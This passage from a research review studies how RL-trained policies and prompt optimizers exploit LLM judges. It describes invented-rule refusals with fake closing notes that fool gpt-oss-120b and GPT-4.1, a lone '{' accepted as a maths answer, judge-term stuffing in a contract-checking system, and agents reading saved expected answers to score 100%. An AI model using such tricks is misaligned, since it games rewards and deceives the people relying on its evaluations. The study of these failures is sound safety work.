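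The judges' prompt marked where the answer began and ended, and included an instruction to treat any answer crafted to get a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues added these defences after policies in early experiments produced such answers.

The discriminative and reasoning judges looked about equally good on a fixed test. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The discriminative 14-billion-parameter judge scored 87.8, up from 41.7 before fine-tuning. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

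### Gold scores that fell and gold scores that rose

The policies exploited every discriminative judge. Most eventually earned the judge's top score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell with the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. For that judge, the researchers also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried stopped the exploitation.

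With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score rose along with the judge's score. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Policies trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge lost gold score towards the end, though less than those trained against the discriminative judge of the same size.

The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to exploit it, even though the reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem. The researchers read more than 100 of the policy's answers and found the same trick in all of them. The policy refused the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and then added a note, placed as if the answer had already ended, declaring the refusal correct.

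In one example, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The answer contained no essay, but gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning, concluded that nothing in the answer was adversarial, and gave it a 9.

The policy exploited a weakness that these two reasoning judges shared with the gold standard. The usual test for exploitation missed this because the gold score rose along with the judge's score. Some of the slow early rise in the gold score may be real improvement, but we can't tell how much because the gold standard rewards baseless refusals.

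The failure of gpt-oss-120b is not surprising, since it was also easy to manipulate in the comparison of ten judges. Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the format, content and structure of the prompt and adding rules aimed at this specific trick. The model still missed it, although OpenAI had trained it with prompt injection (text that poses as instructions) in mind.

### From a small fine-tuned judge to GPT-4.1

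The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a prompted model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and that was not used in the training. Liu and colleagues used it as the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4.1 compared two answers instead of scoring one at a time as their own judges had, and the prompt and user requests were also different.

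On the benchmark's 250 creative-writing requests, GPT-4.1 scored the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy at 89.6%, which corresponds to beating Gemini 2.0 Flash about nine times in ten. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and GPT-4.1 itself scored 78.6%. Among the 28 published models, only o3 scored higher than the policy, at 92.4%. On 500 harder requests, mostly on topics such as software and mathematics, the same policy scored 39.1%, about the same as Qwen3-32B.

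Retraining a small fine-tuned judge might block the trick in the next run, but a policy that has already learned it can use it on other models. The result also makes a prompted frontier model somewhat less reassuring as a final check, because GPT-4.1, a larger model, accepted the exploit even though the policy had never received a score from it.

The evidence for this kind of transfer is narrow. Of the three policies, only Llama reached such high scores on Arena-Hard. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two may share weaknesses that another developer's model lacks. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a policy directly against a prompted frontier model, and stronger judges have appeared since. They did train policies against a prompted Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had no fine-tuning. This small judge was no safer to train against, since its scores rose quickly while the gold scores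 improved only a little.

Other experiments show transfer between model families, though with ordinary mistakes instead of invented rules. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 models wrote answers to grade-school maths problems, judged those answers without a key, and learned to prefer the ones they had accepted. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

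Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to other prompted judges. The table shows how many they accepted before and after this training.

| Prompted judge | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
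| A Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge, all accepting | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The policy had trained against only one of these judges, but all of them came to accept its wrong answers more often. Requiring judges from three model families to agree reduced the number of wrong answers accepted, but that number still rose during training.

Wang found that how well exploits transfer to another judge depends on which judge the policy learned to fool. Llama-3.2-3B re-scored wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes. Exploits learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge barely transferred, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Those learned against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges partly transferred, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36, although the figures for the largest judge include some correct answers that the automatic grading had misread as wrong.

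The results from Liu and colleagues fit the same pattern. Exploits of the discriminative judges didn't get high scores from gpt-oss-120b, while exploits of the better reasoning judges got high scores from both it and GPT-4.1. This is probably because a stronger judge rejects the tricks that work only on weak models, so the policy keeps searching until it finds one that works on more models. If so, a better judge delays exploitation but can leave the developer with an exploit that is harder to detect with another model.

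*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also reports that tricks carried over between large prompted judges. It found that reasoning made one such judge more accurate by the end of training and another less accurate.

### Which kind of reasoning mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training to find out why the reasoning judges led to such different gold scores. The table lists the main versions. In the last column, "exploited" means the judge's score rose without a matching rise in gold scores, and "high" means high gold scores, though deceptive outputs can earn them.

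| Judge | Text before the score | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result under the gold standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 87.8 | exploited |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics | none | 89.7 | exploited |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO only | its own reasoning | 85.1 | exploited |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO only | its own reasoning | 86.0 | exploited |
| Qwen3-8B, low effort | distilled, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | exploited |
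| Qwen3-8B, medium effort | distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | better, but below high effort |
| Qwen3-8B, high effort | distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | high |
| Qwen3-4B, high effort | distilled | 85.9 | high |

Reasoning before scoring was not enough to prevent exploitation. The judges trained only with GRPO reasoned before scoring but were not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and policies exploited them much as they exploited the discriminative judges. At 4 billion parameters, distilling that reasoning into the judge raised agreement on the fixed test by less than one point but reversed the result of policy training.

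The amount of reasoning mattered too. gpt-oss-120b can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the researchers trained a judge on its output at each level. Policies raised the low-effort judge's scores faster than the medium-effort judge's, and lost more gold score. But the low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (about 125,000 versus 165,000), so reasoning length may not explain the whole difference.

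Rubrics were an attempt to get the benefit of reasoning without having the judge reason. For each request, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of things to check, and the discriminative 14-billion-parameter judge received this list both during its own training and when scoring the policy. With rubrics, this judge had the highest agreement in the table, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but policies still exploited it.

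Rubrics might have saved considerable compute. The reasoning judge needed four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, as many as training the policy did, and a full run took about 120 hours.

Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from the gold standard's reasoning is essential, but the deceptive outputs suggest that part of the effect may come from weaknesses the judge shares with the gold standard. A judge that closely copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning will probably copy its weaknesses too, so exploiting the judge will raise the gold score instead of lowering it. The GRPO-only judges may have had different weaknesses, so gpt-oss-120b could still detect the exploits. Scoring all the policies with human raters, or with an unrelated gold standard, would help separate the two explanations.

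### Comparing two answers

The researchers repeated the main experiment with pairwise judges, using Qwen3-8B as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. An answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other seven answers in its group. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so they ran no larger tests.

After fine-tuning, the discriminative judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. The results again differed when each judge was used to train a policy. The policy trained against the discriminative judge exploited it, while the one trained against the reasoning judge produced answers that gpt-oss-120b preferred to GPT-4o's.

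These answers were deceptive too, and they were even more effective on Arena-Hard. With the benchmark's correction for style, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without it, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2% and outranked all 28 published models. In an example that Liu and colleagues examined, the policy invented requirements, and GPT-4.1 mistook them for part of the user's request and marked the other answer down for not meeting them.

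### Answering before judging

Reasoning can fail because the judge reads the answer before it starts reasoning. When gpt-oss-120b judged the refused essay, its reasoning started from the policy's claim that a rule forbade essays. R1-Distill-Verifier similarly tried to interpret "{" as the correct number.

Zhou measured this influence on maths problems. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the solution and compare it with the answer shown, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when the prompt made it commit to its own final answer before using the one shown, even though the shown answer remained visible.

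A simple argument shows why the second procedure is safer. Suppose the judge works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match. It can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where both rates refer to the problems that the policy got wrong. The judge could solve about 93% of these, which puts the limit at 7%. The recomputing judge was ten times over it, so the answer shown must have influenced its supposedly independent solution. When Zhou used a judge's independently produced answer as the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout the training.

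The guarantee depends on exact matching, which works for a number but not for an essay or advice. When the judge has to decide which of several different answers is best, the policy can again persuade it. Arena-Hard's template for the harder requests tells the judge to write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the others, and GPT-4.1 had that instruction when it gave the pairwise-trained policy 86.2%.

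### Why direct verdicts held up in mathematics

Policies exploited all the discriminative judges in the experiments on open-ended requests, but in mathematics the discriminative xVerify withstood at least 550 steps of training. The experiments by Liu and colleagues are better controlled, because their discriminative and reasoning judges had the same base models and learned from the same set of answers. They rule out that giving a direct verdict is enough to make a judge robust, so something about the mathematics setting must have protected xVerify.

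Wang's prompted judges, like xVerify, gave verdicts without reasoning first. Their task was narrower than xVerify's, but they had no reference answers, and policies fooled most of them badly. The comparison with xVerify, a fine-tuned judge, isn't exact, but it shows that a narrow task gives little protection by itself.

A reference answer is a more convincing explanation. Without one, a discriminative judge has to estimate quality in a single step, can't check the details, and probably relies more on how good answers usually look. On fixed tests, reference answers do help judges that give verdicts without reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues found that a reference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy without reasoning from 60.1% to 70.3% on Chat Hard. But no one has trained policies against the same discriminative judge with and without a reference answer.

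Giving a judge the reference answer does not always prevent exploitation. In Zhao and colleagues' training run, the Qwen2.5-72B judge had the reference answer and gave a yes or no, but it still accepted "Thought Process:". So xVerify's resistance must also depend on its fine-tuning, its prompt, or both.

The kind of training data might explain the difference, but the amount can't, because xVerify was trained on about 43,000 examples and the judges for open-ended requests on about 164,000. xVerify's labels depended on whether an answer matched the key, so polish alone would rarely have predicted them. Preferences between open-ended answers often correlate with polish, which a judge can learn as a shortcut. This explanation remains untested in policy training, although examples of bias made discriminative judges much harder to sway in the fixed tests by Zhou and colleagues.

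In the mathematics setting, a rule-based checker ran before the judge as an additional safeguard. In tests by Huang and colleagues, such checkers accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and the answers they accepted were almost always correct. A policy that gave correct answers could therefore earn most of its reward from the checker, without the judge. But R1-Distill-Verifier was exploited despite running behind the same checker, so the checker can't fully explain why other judges resisted exploitation.

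xVerify might also have failed with longer training. Larger discriminative judges delayed exploitation on open-ended requests but didn't prevent it, and 550 steps may have been too few for the policy to find xVerify's weakness. The policy's rising score on competition problems is evidence against this, because it shows that the policy was still learning real mathematics.

When a developer has an answer key, the evidence favours a discriminative judge trained to compare answers with the key. For open-ended requests, a reasoning judge is the better choice, provided that people read samples of the outputs throughout training, especially after the score jumps suddenly.

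## Do results from reinforcement learning hold for prompt search and best-of-n selection?

Many developers use a judge to pick the best of several answers from a fixed model, or to search for a better prompt or program, without ever training a policy against it. Most of the evidence on exploitation comes from reinforcement learning, and these methods differ from it in ways that could make exploitation rarer or more common.

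### What changes when the weights stay fixed

Best-of-n selection can only return answers the model already writes. If the model almost never answers a maths problem with a lone bracket, a few samples will almost never contain one.

A prompt search also tries far fewer candidates than reinforcement learning. The policy that exploited R1-Distill-Verifier had generated about 3.7 million answers by the time it learned to do so, while *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) ran a prompt search for 15 rounds per task. The resulting prompt is also easier to inspect than trained weights, which are hard to interpret. A reviewer who reads the prompt may notice a copied answer or an instruction to use words that raise the judge's score.

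Other differences make exploitation more likely. A prompt applies to every task, so one accepted edit can change all the outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that one added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may barely affect it. Limiting the size of edits therefore doesn't limit how much the outputs can change.

The judge's written feedback may matter most. In GRPO, the policy gets one number per answer and has to find a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. Many prompt searches pass the judge's comments to a capable model that proposes the next prompt. If the judge writes that an explanation lacks a certain term, the proposer can add the term to the next prompt, whether or not that improves the explanation. Accurate comments can also speed up real improvement. Discriminative judges such as xVerify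 write no comments, so the proposer gets no written guidance toward either exploits or real improvements.

### The chance of finding a rare flaw

Suppose a model produces a flawed pattern with probability p and the judge accepts it with probability f. Each candidate then exploits the judge with probability pf, and the chance that at least one of n independent candidates does so is

1 − (1 − pf)^n

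The table below uses p = 0.1% and n = 2,000 as an illustration. The first two judges' acceptance rates are the ones *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports for "{". For xVerify, the table uses 0.4%, its highest acceptance rate for any string in that study.

| Judge | f (%) | Chance of at least one exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, fine-tuned | 63 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, prompted | 13 | 23% |
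| xVerify-0.5B, fine-tuned | 0.4 | under 1% |

The assumed p of 0.1% is high. Even if all 19 worthless answers among that study's 174,760 samples had been lone brackets, p would be about 0.01%, and the chance with R1-Distill-Verifier would fall from 72% to 13%. Most best-of-n systems also use far fewer than 2,000 candidates. With ten candidates and p at 0.1%, the chance is 0.6%.

In best-of-n selection, an exploit that the judge accepts must still be chosen over the other accepted answers. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, and 400 of the 2,000 candidates are correct, a random choice among the accepted answers will pick an exploit such as a bracket well under 1% of the time. On a problem that the model can't solve, the bracket may be the only accepted answer. Best-of-n selection should therefore be most vulnerable to exploits on hard problems, as reinforcement learning was.

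The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, which may not be true even in best-of-n. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same string and problem will accept either every bracket for that problem or none. The chance is then f × (1 − (1 − p)^n), which is 54% instead of 72% for R1-Distill-Verifier.

A search that builds on its winners breaks the assumption in the other direction, because a flaw stops being rare once the search has found it. Suppose an accepted bracket gets into the pool and the search derives ten new candidates from it, each with a 50% chance of keeping the flaw. If f is 63%, the chance that at least one of the ten exploits the judge is 98%.

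A prompt can also tell a model to use the exploit only on tasks it can't solve. If a model solves half of its tasks and can tell which half, telling it to write "{" whenever it is stuck would give a score of about 82% with R1-Distill-Verifier, 57% with the original DeepSeek model and 50% with xVerify, although the true rate is 50% in every case. On a test of 50 tasks, the 32-point gain with R1-Distill-Verifier would be easy to detect, but the 7-point gain with the DeepSeek model is only three or four tasks and could easily look like noise.

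### How far best-of-n moves from the original model

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model to measure how much optimization has taken place. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, while *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives it as an upper bound. Ties show why the true value can be lower. If a judge gave all the candidates the same score, selection would be random and the divergence would be zero.

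Best-of-n at a divergence of 5.9 nats has been through more optimization than a reinforcement learning policy at the same divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence is unrelated to the reward, and their policies needed much more of it than best-of-n did, both to improve and to overoptimize.

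The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The judge's own score is therefore a better basis for comparing them than divergence.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that performance grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed divergence. The formula fitted both best-of-n and a method that raises the probability of high-scoring answers directly. It implies that extra candidates eventually stop helping unless the proxy also gets more training data. The proxies were reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so the formula may not describe prompted judges.

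Distance alone also can't show how dangerous a search is. Wahi calculated the effect of best-of-n on an imaginary model with five possible outputs. When the scorer overrated two rare outputs, true quality first rose from 0.31 to 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10 as n grew. When the scorer overrated the most common output, which the model produced half the time, quality fell from the start. With only four candidates, that output would be selected 94% of the time. A judge that overrates something the model often writes, such as confident padding, can therefore make even a very small search select worse outputs.

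### Fine-tuned judges choosing among ten answers

The most direct evidence on selection comes from JETTS, a benchmark that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. They tested ten fine-tuned judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and instruction following. Eight open models wrote the answers. The judges had three tasks:

- **Reranking:** choose the best of ten finished answers.
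- **Beam search:** repeatedly choose which unfinished answers the model should continue, one line at a time.
- **Refinement:** write a critique that the model uses to revise its answer, up to nine times.

One of the ten answers in reranking was the greedy answer, which the model writes by always taking the most probable next token. The benchmark scores a judge by its helpfulness

h = (judge − greedy) / (perfect − greedy)

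where each term is the accuracy obtained by that way of choosing. A judge with h below 0 does worse than simply keeping the greedy answer. The table gives the results for answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to GSM8K problems, with h calculated from the published accuracies.

| Way of choosing | Correct (%) | h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 82.1 | −0.33 |
| Greedy answer | 85.7 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 87.1 | 0.13 |
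| SFR-Judge-8B, fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1 | 0.32 |
| Most common final answer | 90.8 | 0.48 |
| SFR-Judge-70B, fine-tuned | 93.7 | 0.75 |
| Perfect choice | 96.4 | 1 |

SFR-Judge-8B and the prompted Llama started from the same weights and used the same judging prompts, so fine-tuning probably accounts for the 2-point difference. Across the benchmark, fine-tuned judges of about this size did much better than the prompted Llama on instruction following, somewhat better on mathematics, and worse on code. JETTS included no prompted frontier judge.

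Scores averaged over all datasets and answering models were much lower. The top reranking score was 0.177, for Skywork-Critic-70B, and the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 scored −0.107. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic scored 0.039, although it was only about 4 points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version on RewardBench. In best-of-n, one model writes all the candidates, but different models wrote the two answers in each RewardBench pair. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this makes RewardBench easier, because style can reveal the better answer.

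No judge that could write critiques made refinement with them better than both reranking and the greedy answer. The researchers read more than 100 refinements and found that some critiques praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, while others criticized the style of correct answers. Some of these style criticisms led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. A prompt search that passed such critiques to its proposer would push it to focus on style.

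Later judges may be better. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports strong best-of-n results for fine-tuned judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters that can use tools. Some of the answers they judged came from JETTS, but the judges' developers ran these tests themselves.

### When selection inflates the score

JETTS measures how much a judge helps, so a bad choice in its results could reflect either a random error or a consistent weakness. Random error alone can waste most of the benefit of selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. When the judge chose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

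Much of that 0.47 came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get good answers from every model. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the two raised the share of the gain from 21% to 61%. JETTS also found that comparing pairs usually worked better than rating answers one by one. When rating individually, the most lenient judges gave all ten answers the same high rating.

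Chenyu Zhou tested directly for exploitation, using 1,920 programs written for LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. Prompted judges without a reference answer picked from 16 candidates per problem, and unit tests served as the gold standard. Selection inflated the judges' scores without any training. Inflation was 0.588 for Qwen3-1.7B when it judged its own programs and 0.378 for Qwen3-8B, on a measure where 0 means no inflation.

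Changing one word in the instructions to make them lenient instead of strict moved Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. Making judges commit to their own solution first reduced the inflation for those that could solve the problems, but made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse. So prompt wording matters in selection, and answering before judging can help, as found in other settings. The experiment included no fine-tuned judges.

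### Prompts written for the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the clearest case of a prompt search exploiting a judge, in a production system for checking contracts. An AI agent flagged faulty clauses and explained why, and a prompted judge from a 2026 family of frontier models decided whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. An optimizer then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its score.

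The optimizer exploited the judge's bias toward certain terms by having the agent wrap every explanation in fixed wording full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which looked like a real improvement on the scoreboard, but the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

This is one engineer's field report, not a controlled experiment. The test sets used to score explanations have at most 19 cases each. No single set that small could produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures seem to cover different cases. The direction of the result is still informative because the trick required only a proposer that could work out what the judge scored highly, without odd strings or training.

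Some of the failures in the same system had little to do with the judge. Agents with access to files found saved copies of the expected answers and scored 100% on a 47-case test, compared with 68.1% without access. In another search, meant to improve a judge's prompt, the optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the scoring program filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the average human rating than the 4s and 5s the judge had given before, and the search selected the placeholder prompt. Using a fine-tuned judge instead of a prompted one would not have prevented either failure.

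The search procedure also matters. In PrefPO, a GPT-5 judge compares the outputs of two prompts, without seeing the prompts themselves, and writes feedback. GPT-5 then also rewrites the losing prompt. Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on 148 instructions whose requirements a program can check, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The original prompts met all the requirements 39.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for PrefPO's prompts and 84.5% for prompts from TextGrad, an older search method that also used GPT-5 in this test.

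The program's checks confirm that the outputs improved, but the researchers also used the pass rate to choose each final prompt, so the gold standard wasn't held out from the search. GPT-4.1 flagged 37.2% of PrefPO's prompts and 85.8% of TextGrad's as gaming the criteria. Those rates depend on another language model's judgments, with only a preliminary check by people. If they are roughly right, TextGrad produced such prompts more than twice as often as PrefPO, even though the same frontier model guided both searches.

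### Testing a prompt with another judge

Rescoring the outputs of finished prompts with a different judge is an easy way to look for exploitation, and the results so far are mixed. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compared prompts from two search methods, PDO and SPO, with Llama 3.3 as the judge. PDO's prompts scored 4.68 on average and SPO's scored 4.50. Judges from other model families also put PDO ahead when they rescored the same outputs. This suggests that PDO's lead wasn't specific to Llama 3.3, but it doesn't show whether both sets of prompts had inflated scores.

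*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) ran prompt searches on legal questions with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Searching with the strict judge produced narrow prompts that tended to overfit particular cases. Prompts optimized for the lenient judge transferred better to the strict judge than the reverse, and sometimes beat prompts optimized for the strict judge directly, so the paper recommends searching with a lenient judge. That advice is risky where exploitation is the main concern, because a lenient judge also accepts more bad answers, and a second judge's approval doesn't prove that a legal answer is right.

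Testing on new cases gives weaker protection when the same judge scores them. On the largest set of contracts in Wahi's system, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 cases used in the search and by 10.5 points on 19 that the optimizer never saw. This is fair evidence that the prompt wasn't just fitted to the search cases. But a prompt stuffed with terms the judge rewards would also do well on unseen cases, because the same judge scores those too.

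### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have run the same prompt or program search with both a fine-tuned judge and a prompted frontier judge, then checked both results against human judgments or another independent measure. All the prompt searches above used prompted judges, while JETTS tested mainly fine-tuned judges in selection. Program search with a fine-tuned judge also appears to have no direct evidence.

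Until someone runs that experiment, the false-positive rates are the most transferable part of the reinforcement-learning evidence. A judge that accepts "{" as the answer to 63% of problems will do so whether the "{" came from a trained policy, a lucky sample or a rewritten prompt. The frequency of each pattern transfers much less well, because a capable proposer can write a prompt that makes a rare pattern common in one step. A developer could estimate that frequency for prompt search by running the proposer for a few rounds with the judge's feedback and counting the patterns in the outputs its prompts produce.

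These methods can also be chained. Wahi describes systems that optimize a prompt, select the best of several answers written under it, and later train on the selected answers. If the optimized prompt introduces a trick that fools the judge, selection makes the trick more common, and training can then build it into the model's weights. Testing the judge only on the original model's answers would miss the trick, because the optimized prompt has already changed the distribution of answers before selection.
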